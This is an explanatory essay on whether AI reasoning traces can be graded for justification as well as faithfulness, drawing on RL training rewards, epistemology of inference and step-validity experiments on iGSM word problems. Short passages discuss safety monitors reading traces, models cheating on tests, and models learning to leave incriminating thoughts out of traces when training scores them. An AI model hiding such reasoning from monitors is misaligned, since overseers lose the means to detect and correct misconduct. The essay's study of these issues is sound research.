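# Whether AI reasoning traces can be graded as justified, not only as faithful

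## Reasoning traces and the two ways to grade them

A reasoning model is a language model that writes out a series of steps, called a reasoning trace or chain of thought, before it gives an answer. A model asked whether 91 is prime might write out trial divisions, a false start and a check of the result. Most researchers who study traces ask whether they are a true record of what the model computed. A reader can also ask whether the steps are good reasons for the answer, as a referee would with a proof, and a trace can pass either test while failing the other.

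### How a model writes a trace

Language models work in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model takes in all the text so far, including the question, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. A sampling procedure picks one, which is added to the text, and the model runs again on the longer text. The same loop produces both the trace and the answer, usually with no more than a marker between them. The trace is therefore part of the input when the model writes the answer, not a report of reasoning it had already finished elsewhere.

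A single pass through the network has a fixed depth, so it cannot continue until a problem is solved. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) explain that written steps get around this limit because the model can write down a partial result, read it on the next pass and continue for as many steps as the problem needs. For 91, the model could try 2, then 3, then 5, then 7, recording each failure before the next attempt.

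The extra computation can help even when the words mean nothing. Researchers at New York University found in 2024 that strings of dots could substitute for a readable trace, according to Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026). Experts disagree about how far this applies to the strongest current models. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati compares traces to the mumbling people do to jog their memory, where the exact words hardly matter. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, speaking of the model behind a recent mathematical proof, told the magazine that it "is reasoning like a human would". Outsiders would struggle to settle this because OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic do not publish their models' raw traces, and the public sees at best a summary.

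### What training on answers rewards

Models learn to write long traces largely through reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and a score determines which of them become more likely. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) shows that this score can depend very little on the trace. The reward used to train its model DeepSeek-R1-Zero had two parts. For the accuracy reward, a program compared the final answer with the known one or ran the model's code against test cases. The format reward required only that the reasoning and the answer be inside their proper tags.

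The model made sixteen attempts at each question. The training program gave each attempt an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Attempts with a positive advantage became more likely and the rest less likely. Suppose twelve attempts at the 91 question end in the right answer, and all sixteen use the correct format. With one point for a right answer, the average is 0.75 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so every correct attempt gets +0.58 and every wrong one gets −1.73. The correct attempts get the same advantage whether their traces factorise 91, appeal to a superstition about odd numbers or drift into another language.

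DeepSeek-R1-Zero did drift into another language, mixing English and Chinese within a single trace. Meanwhile, its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. For the successor model, DeepSeek-R1, the company added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which made traces easier to read but slightly reduced performance. That reward still did not depend on whether a step was correct. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) makes the general point that rewards of this kind favour traces that help to produce right answers, but do not ensure that the trace is a valid derivation of the answer.

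Good traces might still emerge as a by-product. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (Wen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) proves that they will if correct traces are more likely than incorrect ones to end in the right answer. Let α and β be those two probabilities, respectively, p the current share of correct traces and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. With enough attempts per question, the average advantage of a correct trace approaches (1 − p)(α − β)/σ and that of an incorrect one approaches −p(α − β)/σ, so correct traces become more common as long as α is larger than β.

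The argument is sound but limited. The pressure depends on the gap between α and β, which is wide on a long problem with a numerical answer because bad reasoning rarely produces the right number. The gap is narrower on a yes-or-no question, where a blind guess is right half the time. The result also holds only on average, so an individual bad trace that reaches the right answer still gets the full reward. "Correct" here describes the text of the trace. The proof contains no term for what the model computed, so it gives no reason to expect the trace to record that computation accurately.

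Experiments disagree on whether answer-only training improves reasoning traces. Wen and colleagues had a second model judge the traces of a 32-billion-parameter model, and found that after answer-only training it more often got both trace and answer right. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 40 kinds of puzzle and mathematics task. On 19 of them, the answer came to depend less on the trace during training. On 17, the trace became a worse basis for a second model to work out an answer without seeing the question. Where both measures ended low, a model trained to answer without a trace did about as well. That suggests answer-only training improves the steps where the model needs them to get the answer, and elsewhere allows them to stop contributing to it. Results from a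 3-billion-parameter model can't establish how often the largest models don't need the steps.

In practice, training sometimes does take the trace into account. *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a policy against scoring traces directly, because a model could learn to leave out incriminating thoughts. It also reports that OpenAI accidentally scored traces while training several released models. Anthropic has disclosed a similar error that exposed about 8% of traces to the reward, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

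### Reporting a cause and giving a reason

A reasoning trace is *faithful* if it correctly reports what in the model's computation produced the answer, which is a descriptive question. Grading a trace for *justification* means judging whether it gives good enough reasons for the answer, which is a normative question because it applies a standard. In arithmetic or formal logic, the standard is strict and is called *trace validity*. A trace is valid if each step is correct by the rules of the domain and the steps together yield the answer. Checking validity does not measure faithfulness, as Puduppully and colleagues say of their own experiments.

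Philosophers draw a parallel distinction for people. A *normative reason* is a consideration that counts in favour of an action or belief, whether or not it moves anyone. A *motivating reason* is the consideration for which someone acts or believes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) illustrates both with a finance minister who brings in a tax on sugary drinks. The tax will reduce child obesity, which is a normative reason for it. If the minister is corrupt, her motivating reason may be that her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. She could then make an excellent argument for the tax in her speech to parliament while giving a false account of why she introduced it.

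The encyclopedia also distinguishes explanatory reasons from motivating ones. Othello's motivating reason for killing Desdemona is her supposed infidelity. The explanatory reason is the fact that he believes she was unfaithful, though he deliberates about her conduct, not his beliefs. A faithfulness test looks for causes of a model's answer, and a cause need not be anything the model treated as a consideration in the answer's favour. Calling such a cause the model's "motivating reason" therefore requires further argument.

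For beliefs, the corresponding terms are propositional and doxastic justification. If someone knows that Simon said he would be home and that Simon is reliable, she has sufficient reasons to believe that he is home. This gives her *propositional justification* for believing it, even if she never considers the question. If she properly forms the belief because of what Simon said, her belief has *doxastic justification*. Silva and Oliveira's *Propositional Justification and Doxastic Justification* gives the usual three conditions for doxastic justification, which are that the person has sufficient reasons, that she holds the belief, and that the belief is appropriately connected to those reasons. If she believes Simon is home on a whim, and not because of what he said, she meets the first two conditions but not the third.

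Most epistemologists explain that connection as *basing*, the relation between a belief and the reasons for which someone holds it. Even basing may not be enough, because someone can base a belief on the right facts but use them in the wrong way. Silva and Oliveira discuss a juror who knows all the evidence against a guilty man and infers his guilt from it, but who trusts the evidence to show guilt because she read so in tea leaves.

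### One answer, four traces

Suppose a model answers, correctly, that 91 is not prime. Here are four ways it might have got there.

| The trace | What produced the answer | Faithful? | Good reason? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "91 = 7 × 13, so it is not prime" | The model found the factors and used them | Yes | Yes |
| "91 = 7 × 13, so it is not prime" | The model recalled that 91 is not prime | No | Yes |
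| "91 ends in 1, so it is not prime" | The model applied that rule of thumb | Yes | No |
| "91 is divisible by 3, so it is not prime" | The model recalled that 91 is not prime | No | No |

The rule of thumb is bad because 11, 31, 41, 61 and 71 all end in 1 and are prime. A model that writes it down has accurately reported a poor method. The claim about 3 is false, since 3 × 30 is 90.

The two traces with the factorisation are identical, character for character. Anyone who can multiply can confirm that 7 × 13 is a conclusive reason for the answer, but can't tell from the trace whether the model used it. The factors come before the answer, but that doesn't show that the model relied on them. Yu and colleagues found tasks on which cutting the trace short barely changed the answer, which they take to mean that the model had effectively settled on the answer before the trace began. A factorisation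 that a model supplies for an answer it holds on other grounds is a *rationalisation*. The term can sound too harsh, since memory may be a good source for the fact that 91 is not prime, even if it doesn't appear in the trace.

The answer alone reveals even less, since all four cases end in the same correct "no" and an accuracy benchmark gives each of them full marks. Nwadike and colleagues make this criticism of such benchmarks, noting that a model that has seen thousands of similar questions may be completing a familiar pattern. Further questions help somewhat. Asking about 31 would expose the rule about final digits, and asking about 8,633, which is 89 × 97, would probably defeat a model that only remembers small cases. But those answers are evidence of what the model can do across many numbers, and a model that can factorise may still have recalled the answer for 91. Correct answers come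 with invalid traces outside toy cases too, as 31.6% did on the hardest problems that Puduppully and colleagues set.

### What a justified conclusion needs

"Good reason" in the table is too coarse for harder cases. A trace must meet four requirements to be graded as fully justified, and the 91 example can fail each one separately.

1. Support: the steps, if true, are enough to establish the answer or make it sufficiently likely. "91 ends in 1" is true and fails here.
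2. Premises: the claims the steps start from are true, or at least reasonable to start from, and they omit no *defeater*, a further fact that would cancel or weaken the support. "91 is divisible by 3" would settle the matter if it were true, and fails here.
3. Basing: the answer rests on the reasons stated. The factorisation that follows mere recall fails here.
4. Answerability: someone stands behind the reasons, which means defending them under challenge, withdrawing them when refuted and acting in line with them later. A model that writes 91 = 7 × 13 and, a page on, treats 91 as prime fails here, however it reached its first answer.

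A reader can assess support and premises from the text and knowledge of the subject. Basing depends on the computation, and answerability depends on what happens afterwards. Philosophers disagree about whether a conclusion needs all four to count as justified, and people who use traces do not all need the same ones.

A mathematician checking a model's proof needs to know whether the premises are true and whether they support the conclusion. If every line holds, the proof establishes the theorem, even if the model found the idea by accident and wrote the argument afterwards.

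Someone whose loan application a bank has turned down needs more than a reason that would justify the refusal. Suppose the bank's model gives low income as the reason, and the applicant's income really is too low for the loan, but the model in fact decided on her postcode. The stated reason is sound but useless to her, because a better-paid job would not change the outcome and she has no chance to contest the use of her postcode. She also needs somebody at the bank who must defend the reason or withdraw it.

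Faithfulness matters most to a safety monitor, a person or program that reads traces for signs of misconduct. A trace that openly records a plan to cheat on a test is a poor justification for the resulting answer, but it is the evidence the monitor is looking for. The mathematician would give a better grade to a well-argued trace that leaves the plan out, even though that trace is worse for the monitor because it hides the misconduct.

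## Whether justification depends on how a conclusion was reached

A mathematician can check a model's proof line by line without knowing how the model found it. Many philosophers view justification in general the same way and hold that an argument is good or bad regardless of what the person giving it was thinking. Their critics reply that a justification always belongs to somebody, and that even an excellent argument doesn't justify a person's belief if she holds the belief on other grounds. A reader who knows the subject can grade a trace from its text unless the critics are right, in which case the grade also depends on the model's computation.

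### Discovery and justification

The philosopher of science Reichenbach (1938) gave this separation its usual names in *Experience and Prediction*. He called the way a thinker finds a result the *context of discovery*, and the way the thinker presents it to others the *context of justification*. Real thinking is "vague and fluctuating" and skips steps that a complete argument would need, so no theory of knowledge could be both logically complete and true to psychology. Reichenbach therefore wanted epistemology, the study of knowledge, to examine a "logical substitute", a set of steps that could justifiably connect the starting point to the conclusion, replacing the thinker's actual steps. This is called a *rational reconstruction*. A published proof comes close to one, and it is no objection to the proof that its author never thought in that order.

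Reichenbach kept some connection to psychology. His "postulate of correspondence" requires a rational reconstruction to correspond to actual thinking, and a thinker who sees a good one feels that he understands only now what he meant. A rational reconstruction is thus a tidied version of somebody's thought, and an unrelated argument that happens to reach the same conclusion would not obviously qualify. People can easily overlook this condition when they quote the distinction as a slogan.

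Richard Wasserstrom applied the distinction to law in *The Judicial Decision* (1961). The American legal realists of the 1920s and 1930s had complained that judges decide on a hunch and then write opinions full of rules and precedents, as if these had led them to the result. Wasserstrom answered that an opinion sets out why the decision is legally right, not how the judge reached it. If a scientist found a vaccine by drawing its formula out of a hat, colleagues would still judge it by whether it worked. Similarly, an opinion can be a sound justification even if it is entirely false as a record of the judge's thinking.

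A reasoning trace, like a judicial opinion, reads like a record of deliberation. But a court that publishes an opinion is expected to apply the same rule to the next case, and lawyers can hold it to that, even if the opinion was written after the decision was made. Nothing comparable binds a model to its trace, so the trace may not constrain what the model does later.

McDowell (2018) explains in *Sellars and the Space of Reasons* that, for Wilfrid Sellars, calling a state knowledge places it in the "logical space of reasons", the space of "justifying and being able to justify what one says", rather than describing it empirically. Sellars compared attempts to analyse such statements into natural facts with the "naturalistic fallacy" in ethics, the supposed mistake of defining "good" in natural terms. McDowell adds that statements about knowledge are still factual, but are distinguished by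 the kind of understanding they give. Citing a person's reasons shows that her belief made sense from her point of view, whereas mechanics makes an event intelligible by showing that such things regularly happen.

On this view, a complete map of a model's activations would not be a judgment about whether its answer is justified. But Sellars still treats the thinker as relevant to justification. McDowell reserves the space of reasons, in its primary sense, for those who respond to reasons "as such". An animal that flees a predator responds to something that is in fact a reason to flee, but it can't step back and ask whether it should. A text that sets out good reasons doesn't show that its producer can step back in this way.

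### Whose reason it is

Boghossian (2019) argues in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility* that to ask for the justification of a judgment is to ask what reason a particular person has for making it, and that only a psychological fact about her can make something her reason. A prominent philosopher had told him that inference belongs to the context of discovery and is therefore of no interest to epistemology, a view he calls misguided.

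It is hard to say which psychological fact is needed. Causation alone isn't enough, as Boghossian's earlier paper *What is inference?* (2012) shows with an example from Alvin Plantinga. A man's belief that he sees Aline startles him so much that he drops his coffee, and he comes to believe that his shirt is stained. The first belief helped to cause the second, but he did not infer the second from the first.

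A direct causal link between two thoughts is not enough to make the step from one to the other reasoning. Boghossian imagines a habitual depressive in whom the thought "I am having so much fun" always causes the thought "there is so much suffering in the world". The link is direct and depends on what the thoughts are about, which is all that the philosopher Hilary Kornblith requires of reasoning, but it is still only an association. Requiring the first thought to support the second would exclude this case, but it would also mean that bad reasoning is not reasoning and cannot be criticised as such.

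On Boghossian's account, the depressive does not regard his fun as evidence of the world's suffering. Boghossian therefore adopts the *taking condition*: to infer is to take the premises to support the conclusion, and to draw the conclusion because of that. The idea goes back to a remark by the logician Gottlob Frege.

Boghossian gives further arguments for the condition. It explains why it is odd to say "Q, therefore P, but that is a bad inference", since the speaker denies what she must accept in order to infer P from Q. It explains why a mathematician should be troubled to learn that her argument is only probable, while a scientist need not be, because the mathematician took her premises to guarantee the result. It also explains why nobody could infer Fermat's Last Theorem directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic. The theorem follows from them, but an ordinary person can't see that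 without the proof.

In the Fermat case, a trace that listed the axioms and then stated the theorem would contain one enormous step. That step would never lead from truth to falsehood, but it wouldn't justify the theorem to anyone. So even a grader who looks only at the text and ignores the computation needs a standard for how large a step can be, and that standard seems to depend on what some reader can follow.

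Boghossian argues mainly from responsibility. People blame each other for reasoning badly but not for the associations that occur to them, and he thinks this makes sense only if reasoning is something a person does. Mark Richard objects that a vice-president for quality control is responsible for what the assembly line makes without assembling anything herself. A person might be responsible for her reasoning in the same way, because she can check what an automatic process produces and keep or reject it. Boghossian answers that this explains her responsibility for the belief, which she would have even if it had just popped into her head, but not her responsibility for the process that led to it. A man who doesn't know he is colour-blind makes faulty judgments about colours, but they don't count against his rationality.

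### The regress, and inference without taking

If taking is a belief that the premises support the conclusion, that belief can't be one more premise, as Lewis Carroll showed in 1895. A reasoner who needed the extra premise "these premises support the conclusion" would then need another premise, that the enlarged set supports the conclusion, and so on, and would never reach the conclusion.

Keeping the belief in the background leads to a second regress. Smithies describes it in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, using Boghossian's name for it, the *ingress regress*. A belief about support can help justify an inference only if it is itself justified. If only a further inference can justify it, that inference needs its own justified belief about support, and so on without end.

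Boghossian came to prefer the idea that taking is an intuition. It seems to the thinker that the premises support the conclusion, and a seeming, like a visual appearance, needs no justification. But to use the intuition, the thinker must still go from "P supports Q" and "P" to "Q", which looks like another inference, and this produces the *egress regress*. Boghossian replies with the example of a tennis player who intends to hit a backhand if the ball comes to his left. The intention guides his stroke without his having to reason from it. Smithies doubts this because the player hits a backhand only if he also believes that the ball is coming to his left, and combining the belief with the intention has the form of an inference, however fast it happens.

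Treating takings as intuitions raises another problem. Valaris, in *What Reasoning Might Be*, accepts the taking condition but describes Tom, who believes that certain spots on a face are the mark of a demon and that anyone so marked will soon die. Tom sees the spots on Bob and concludes that Bob will die soon. The spots are actually a sign of advanced disease, so the evidence supports the conclusion, and it seems to Tom that it does. His belief is still unjustified, because his grounds for connecting the spots with death are irrational. If taking were only a seeming, which can't be rational or irrational, there would be nothing in Tom's inference to criticise. A taking must therefore be open to criticism in the way a belief is, which threatens to bring back the regress.

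In *What is inference?* Boghossian also tried to explain taking as following a rule of inference, but again ran into circularity. To follow a rule, a person must apparently work out what it requires in the case at hand, and working that out is inferring. In his 2019 chapter, he acknowledges that he does not discuss the regress.

Smithies recommends giving up the condition. A toddler who hears the front door open and says "Dada!" knows that her father is home, although she has no concept of one thing supporting another. An adult may go to bed wondering whether her friend will cancel tomorrow's bike ride because of the forecast, and wake up knowing that he will. Boghossian would probably call this an intuition that her background beliefs merely caused. Smithies points out that she wouldn't know the ride was off if those beliefs about the friend and the weather weren't knowledge. Her conclusion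 depends on them for its justification as well as its existence, as one expects of an inference.

He also rejects the appeal to responsibility. He argues that toddlers escape blame because they can't yet reflect on their reasons, and it doesn't follow that they have none. Adults are responsible for beliefs they base directly on what they see, and even Boghossian doesn't require taking for those beliefs.

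The condition also fails to separate inference from association, which is what Boghossian introduced it to do. Suppose the depressive does take the fact that he is having fun to support the claim that the world is full of suffering, and these thoughts trigger by association the belief that he is King of Spain. He hasn't inferred that belief. If the same thoughts trigger the belief about suffering by association too, he hasn't inferred that either, even though he now meets the condition. Boghossian concedes that the taking has to cause the conclusion "in the right way", but nobody has managed to say what the right way is.

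Smithies seems to have the stronger argument. Both sides rely on the same unexplained causal relation, so the extra requirement that the thinker take the premises to support the conclusion needs its own justification, and the regress makes that hard to provide. But how a conclusion was reached still matters on Smithies's view. He drops the extra requirement but still requires the belief to be based on the premises, and he treats inference as one kind of basing.

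### Inference described without norms

A psychologist can study inference without considering justification. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum do this in *Inferential Transitions*, where they define a *bare inferential transition* between two mental states. Both states must have parts arranged like the words of a sentence, and the change from one to the other must be due solely to a rule "built into the architecture" of the mind that leads from states with the first structure to states with the second. A rule is built in if the system would always move from the matching input to the matching output, barring breakdowns such as a memory lapse or a blow to the head. The thinker doesn't have to represent the rule, so Carroll's regress doesn't arise.

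This gives them a test for telling inference from association. Someone who learns that bananas are red, and that she was the victim of an elaborate prank, will stop inferring that any given banana is yellow. An association doesn't respond to evidence in this way, and fades only when the person repeatedly meets one item without the other.

They also cite an experiment in which people read a sentence of the form "if p then q" for 2.5 seconds and then saw p for 50 milliseconds, masked so that they did not consciously register it. The flash of p made q easier to process. Flashing q instead did not make p easier to process, although the sentence had brought both to mind. People apparently draw some valid inferences without noticing, but not the matching invalid ones.

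None of this implies that the conclusions are justified, and Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum explicitly set that question aside. Even the logic built into the mind might be poor. In their example, a student named Marcus endures brutal hazing to join a fraternity. He believes that he would have been stupid to put up with it for a mediocre group and that he isn't stupid, so he unconsciously concludes that the group is excellent. The form of his inference is faultless, but the fraternity may still be dreadful. Likewise, showing that a model moves from "91 = 7 × 13" to "91 is not prime" by a built-in rule would establish that it made an inference, provided that its internal states have the right structure, but would not settle whether its conclusion is justified.

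They propose *rich inferential transitions*, which the thinker is also disposed to endorse, for the fuller notion that interests Boghossian. Boghossian had already examined a related suggestion, that a consideration is a person's reason if it caused her belief and she would cite it when asked. He rejects it because what she would say is good evidence about her reason but can't make the consideration her reason. The same objection applies to a model that reliably cites the factorisation when questioned.

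### Whether "justified" has descriptive conditions

W. V. Quine proposed in 1969 that epistemology should become a branch of psychology. *What Is "Naturalized Epistemology"?* (Kim, 1988) reconstructs his argument. Descartes and his successors hoped to derive science from experience without losing certainty. That project fails because observation does not logically entail theory, so Quine asks, "Why not settle for psychology?" Researchers could then study how stimulation of the senses leads people to their theories. Someone who took this approach to AI reasoning traces would study how the traces lead to answers rather than whether they are good reasons for those answers.

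Kim agrees that the search for certainty failed, but argues that requiring certainty was only one answer to the question of what makes a belief justified. Other answers remain, such as accepting probable support in place of proof. In Kim's view, Quine in effect abandons the question, and with it the concept of knowledge, since a person knows something only if she is justified in believing it.

Kim thinks justification is a normative concept, but that its criteria have to be descriptive. It isn't enough to say that a belief is justified when there is "adequate evidence" or "good reason" for it, because those terms need criteria of their own. Descartes, if read psychologically, does give a descriptive criterion for basic beliefs, which are justified when an attentive mind can't doubt them. Kim also appeals to *supervenience*, the principle that two beliefs alike in every descriptive respect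 can't differ in whether they are justified.

Supervenience implies that if the two models that wrote the same factorisation of 91 deserve different grades for their answers, some descriptive difference must account for it. Their computations do differ, but philosophers disagree about whether justification depends on that difference.

Naturalists have a reply to the charge that they abandon norms. In *Naturalism and Rationality*, Hookway says that Quine and others treat the norms of inquiry as instrumental, that is, as advice on how to achieve cognitive ends. For example, "Try every prime up to the square root" is good advice for anyone who wants to know whether 91 is prime. Hookway asks how far this account can go, since people also evaluate the ends, and concepts such as justification may be hard to explain in terms of means and ends.

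Alvin Goldman's "What Is Justified Belief?" (1979) supplies criteria of the kind Kim asks for. Roughly, a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process, one that tends to produce true beliefs. For inference, the process must tend to give true conclusions when its inputs are true, and the inputs must themselves be justified. Goldman called the theory historical because it makes justification depend on how a belief came about. The believer need not know that the process is reliable.

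Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued the opposite in "Evidentialism" (1985). On their view, a belief is justified if it fits the evidence the person has at the time, regardless of how the person came to hold it. They used a separate term, *well-founded*, for a belief that fits the person's evidence and is also based on it. By Kim's strict standard, "fits the evidence" also still needs to be explained, though it does tie justification to the facts of the person's situation.

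These two theories are standard examples of a wider division. An *internalist* holds that whatever justifies a belief must be available to the believer, while an *externalist* holds that a reliable process can be enough. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (Oh, 2024) uses externalism to defend approximate explanations of opaque scientific models, drawing on Juan Durán's *computational reliabilism*. On Durán's account, scientists can be justified in trusting an algorithm because it is technically robust, experts have assessed it and research communities have come to accept it, even if nobody can follow its steps. Oh sets generative models aside, so the argument doesn't cover reasoning traces. If it extends to language models, a user could be justified in believing a reliable model's answer without reading the trace.

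Judging justification by reliability faces the well-known generality problem, which Conee and Feldman pressed in 1998. Every process belongs to many types, and these types differ in reliability. A model that recalls that 91 is not prime is recalling a fact about a two-digit number, which it probably does very well. It is also recalling a fact about whole numbers and predicting the next token, and it may not be as reliable at either of those. Anyone who certifies a model by its benchmark score has already chosen one of these types, perhaps without noticing.

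Evidentialism is hard to apply to models because it is unclear what evidence a model has. The evidence might be only the text in its context window, or it might also include whatever the model stored during training. The trace is part of that text, so it at least should count as evidence.

### What "why did you say that?" asks for

Some writers on AI have reopened the dispute by asking what counts as an explanation. *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves* (2024) argues that a real explanation of an output represents some part of the mechanism that produced it, such as the training data, parameters or activations involved. On this view, a model asked to explain an earlier output only runs again and produces more text, which doesn't represent any part of the mechanism behind the first output.

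Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, replies that people who ask "why did you say that?" usually want reasons rather than a mechanism. These reasons are at the level of content and would make sense of the answer if they were true. People don't report the activity of their neurons when they explain themselves, and Choi sees no reason to hold models to a stricter standard.

Both can be right about different questions. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) distinguishes "why" questions about the process that produced something from "why" questions about the reason for it. Planets are round because of physics, not for a reason, whereas ball bearings are round because a designer wanted them to be. A definition quoted in *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents* (2026) also allows both, since it says a justification explains why a decision is good and may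 or may not do so by explaining how someone made it.

Choi is surely right that nobody wants a list of activations, but the choice between mechanism and content leaves out what actually moved the agent. The corrupt finance minister could cite child obesity when asked why she taxed sugary drinks. That reason is true and makes sense of the tax, so it passes Choi's test. A journalist who later learned about her husband's company would still feel misled, because the journalist wanted to know which consideration moved her. That consideration is a content, not a mechanism, but which content it is depends on a psychological fact about her.

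The comparison with people also supports Choi less than it first seems to. People often give reasons that didn't lead them to their conclusions. Smithies mentions self-deception and after-the-fact rationalisation as familiar findings of social psychology, and listeners treat these as failures when they discover them. But the critics' argument is weaker against traces than against later explanations, because a trace could at least have influenced the answer.

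### A valid trace that made no difference

In the earlier example, a model recalls that 91 is not prime but writes out the factorisation. We can suppose that it would have given the same answer if the trace had been blank or full of nonsense. For now, we will treat its answer as a belief, and discuss later whether models believe anything.

On Wasserstrom's view, the trace earns full marks, because it was never meant as a record of how the model reached its answer and its argument is sound. Reichenbach's view leads to nearly the same result. The factorisation proves the claim, though a strict reader of his postulate might not call it a reconstruction of this model's thinking, since recalling a fact doesn't correspond to factorising a number. For Sellars, the trace matters as a sign that the model can justify what it says. One correct line is weak evidence of that, and the fact that the line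 didn't cause the answer doesn't count against it directly.

Conee and Feldman would grade the answer's justification and its well-foundedness separately. The answer is justified because it fits the evidence, which now includes the factorisation. But it isn't well-founded on the factorisation, because the answer isn't based on it. This is the distinction between propositional and doxastic justification under different names.

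Boghossian and Smithies agree that the factorisation is not the model's reason for its answer. On either account, the answer may still be justified by whatever the memory rests on. Boghossian holds that a stored belief keeps its original basis even after the believer has forgotten it. The trace, though valid, is also irrelevant on Goldman's theory, where justification depends on whether this kind of recall is reliable. It probably is for small numbers, so the answer counts as justified. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum would find no inference from the factors to the answer, but would not take a position on how to grade it.

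These views look closer than they are because the memory alone can justify the answer. If the answer came instead from a blind guess that happened to be right, with the same idle trace, Wasserstrom's verdict would not change, since the argument would be as sound as before. Conee and Feldman could still say that the answer fits the evidence. Goldman would now have to call the answer unjustified because guessing is unreliable, and Boghossian and Smithies would have to agree because the answer would not be based on anything that could justify it.

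Even if justification depends on how a belief was reached, an argument found later can become the basis for that belief. Boghossian allows a belief to change its basis when the thinker explicitly reconsiders it. Suppose a person guesses that 91 is not prime, then finds the factors, and would have changed her mind had she found none. She now believes it because of the factors. If a model's answer came to depend on its factorisation in that way, the initial lucky guess would no longer count against it.

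## Checking that the conclusion follows from the steps

A trace is valid if its steps are correct and together yield the answer. This depends only on the question, the text of the trace and the rules of the domain, so a grader can check it without access to the model's weights or activations. If the domain's rules are strict enough, a program can do the checking.

Nwadike and colleagues want researchers to report validity and faithfulness separately, and they rank claims about reasoning by the evidence behind them. The weakest claims rest on answers alone, and publishing the traces adds little if nobody tests them. A claim becomes much stronger when researchers check every step. Take N traces, let trace j have Tⱼ steps, and let vⱼₜ be 1 if step t of that trace passes the check and 0 if it fails. Nwadike and colleagues then define two rates:

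- The step validity rate, (1/N) Σⱼ (1/Tⱼ) Σₜ vⱼₜ, is the average share of correct steps in a trace.
- The verified solution rate, (1/N) Σⱼ Πₜ vⱼₜ, is the share of traces without a single bad step.

If one five-step trace has no errors and another has one bad step, the step validity rate is 0.9 and the verified solution rate is 0.5. The gap widens as traces get longer. If every step has an independent 99% chance of being right, the step validity rate stays at 99% at any length, but only about 60% of 50-step traces contain no error.

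Neither rate measures faithfulness, so Nwadike and colleagues propose a separate intervention faithfulness rate. To compute it, researchers alter a step that ought to matter and count how often the answer changes as it should. For validity, Nwadike and colleagues prefer mechanical checks to anyone's impression that a step is plausible, and they treat a model's grading against a rubric as weaker evidence.

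A program can check few ordinary traces, because they are loose prose that can run for pages. The most exact results therefore come from small models and artificial problems, where the program has a record of every correct step.

### The manatee problem

iGSM is a generator of artificial school word problems. Tian Ye and colleagues built it, and took the success of small models on it as evidence that such models learn to reason and plan. Puduppully and colleagues used it to find out whether correct answers come with valid traces.

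One of their examples is a word problem about manatees. Each manatee has 18 ilea (the ileum is part of the gut). The number of manatees in each salt marsh is 3 more than the number of ilea in each manatee. Each manatee has as many salivary glands as the marsh has manatees, and each estuary has 2 walruses. How many organs does the salt marsh have?

All arithmetic is modulo 23, which means dividing each result by 23 and keeping only the remainder. The generator supplies this correct trace:

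| Letter | Quantity | Calculation |
|---|---|---|
| w | Ilea per manatee | 18 |
| A | Manatees per salt marsh | 3 + w = 21 |
| Q | Salivary glands per manatee | A = 21 |
| m | Organs per manatee | Q + w = 39, which leaves 16 |
| z | Organs per salt marsh | A × m = 336, which leaves 14 |

The answer is 14. The walruses don't affect it. The problem never defines the last two quantities, so a solver has to infer that the number of organs in a manatee is its ilea plus its salivary glands, and that the number in the marsh is that sum times the number of manatees.

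The generator also keeps a graph of which quantities each quantity depends on. A program uses this graph to check a model's trace step by step:

1. Each step uses only letters that an earlier step has defined. A trace that calculated m before defining Q would fail.
2. Each step uses exactly the inputs in the graph. For m, these are Q and w.
3. The arithmetic is right modulo 23. Writing 21 × 16 = 15 would fail.
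4. The trace ends by defining the quantity in the question. A trace that stopped at m = 16 would fail.

Suppose a model calculates m as A + w instead of Q + w. A is the number of manatees in a marsh, which is irrelevant to counting the organs inside one manatee. But A and Q are both 21, so the step still gives 16 and the trace still ends at 14. The program rejects it anyway, because it checks which quantities were used against those required, not their values.

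This verdict is debatable. The problem defines Q as equal to A, so a solver may substitute one for the other, and A + w would still be correct if the 18 were a different number. A better example of an unsound step comes from a trace that one of the models wrote. The problem set a stork's thalami at 7 more than an owl's organs, and the model added 7 to the owl's cells instead. The result was right because the owl's organs and cells both happened to number 0, but with other figures it would generally have been wrong.

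The program is also too lenient because it ignores which operation combines the inputs. In another problem, an anteater area contains 2 geckos with 6 bones each, 7 crocodiles with none and 1 lizard with 8, so the total is 20. The model swapped the bone counts for the crocodiles and the lizard, and got 22. Its trace passed because it used all the right quantities and made no arithmetic errors. A "valid" trace in this study can therefore end in a wrong answer, which the ordinary definition of validity rules out.

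### Right answers with invalid traces

Puduppully and colleagues trained models of 124 million parameters from scratch on problems of up to 15 operations. In the main experiment, every training trace was valid and contained no unnecessary steps. They then tested this model on 4,096 new problems at each of several lengths, including lengths not in its training data.

| | 15 operations | 20 operations | 23 operations |
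|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 4,047 | 3,410 | 2,376 |
| Correct answers with an invalid trace | 20 (0.5%) | 256 (7.5%) | 750 (31.6%) |
| Share of those traces that pass every surface check | 95.0% | 78.1% | 51.2% |

A surface check, which uses only the trace, can catch an undefined letter, a garbled line or a false equation. To find the remaining errors, a reader has to compare the trace with the problem. At 23 operations, about half of the invalid traces behind correct answers would pass a check of only form and arithmetic. None of the invalid traces in the table failed because of arithmetic, since the model calculated accurately but often used the wrong quantities.

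Wrong inputs accounted for 377 of the 750 invalid traces at 23 operations. In 234 of these, the wrong quantity or the resulting value happened to equal the right one. In 119, a later multiplication by zero cancelled the error. In 20, the wrong value carried through to the end, but the answer still matched. In the other 4, the model never used the value again.

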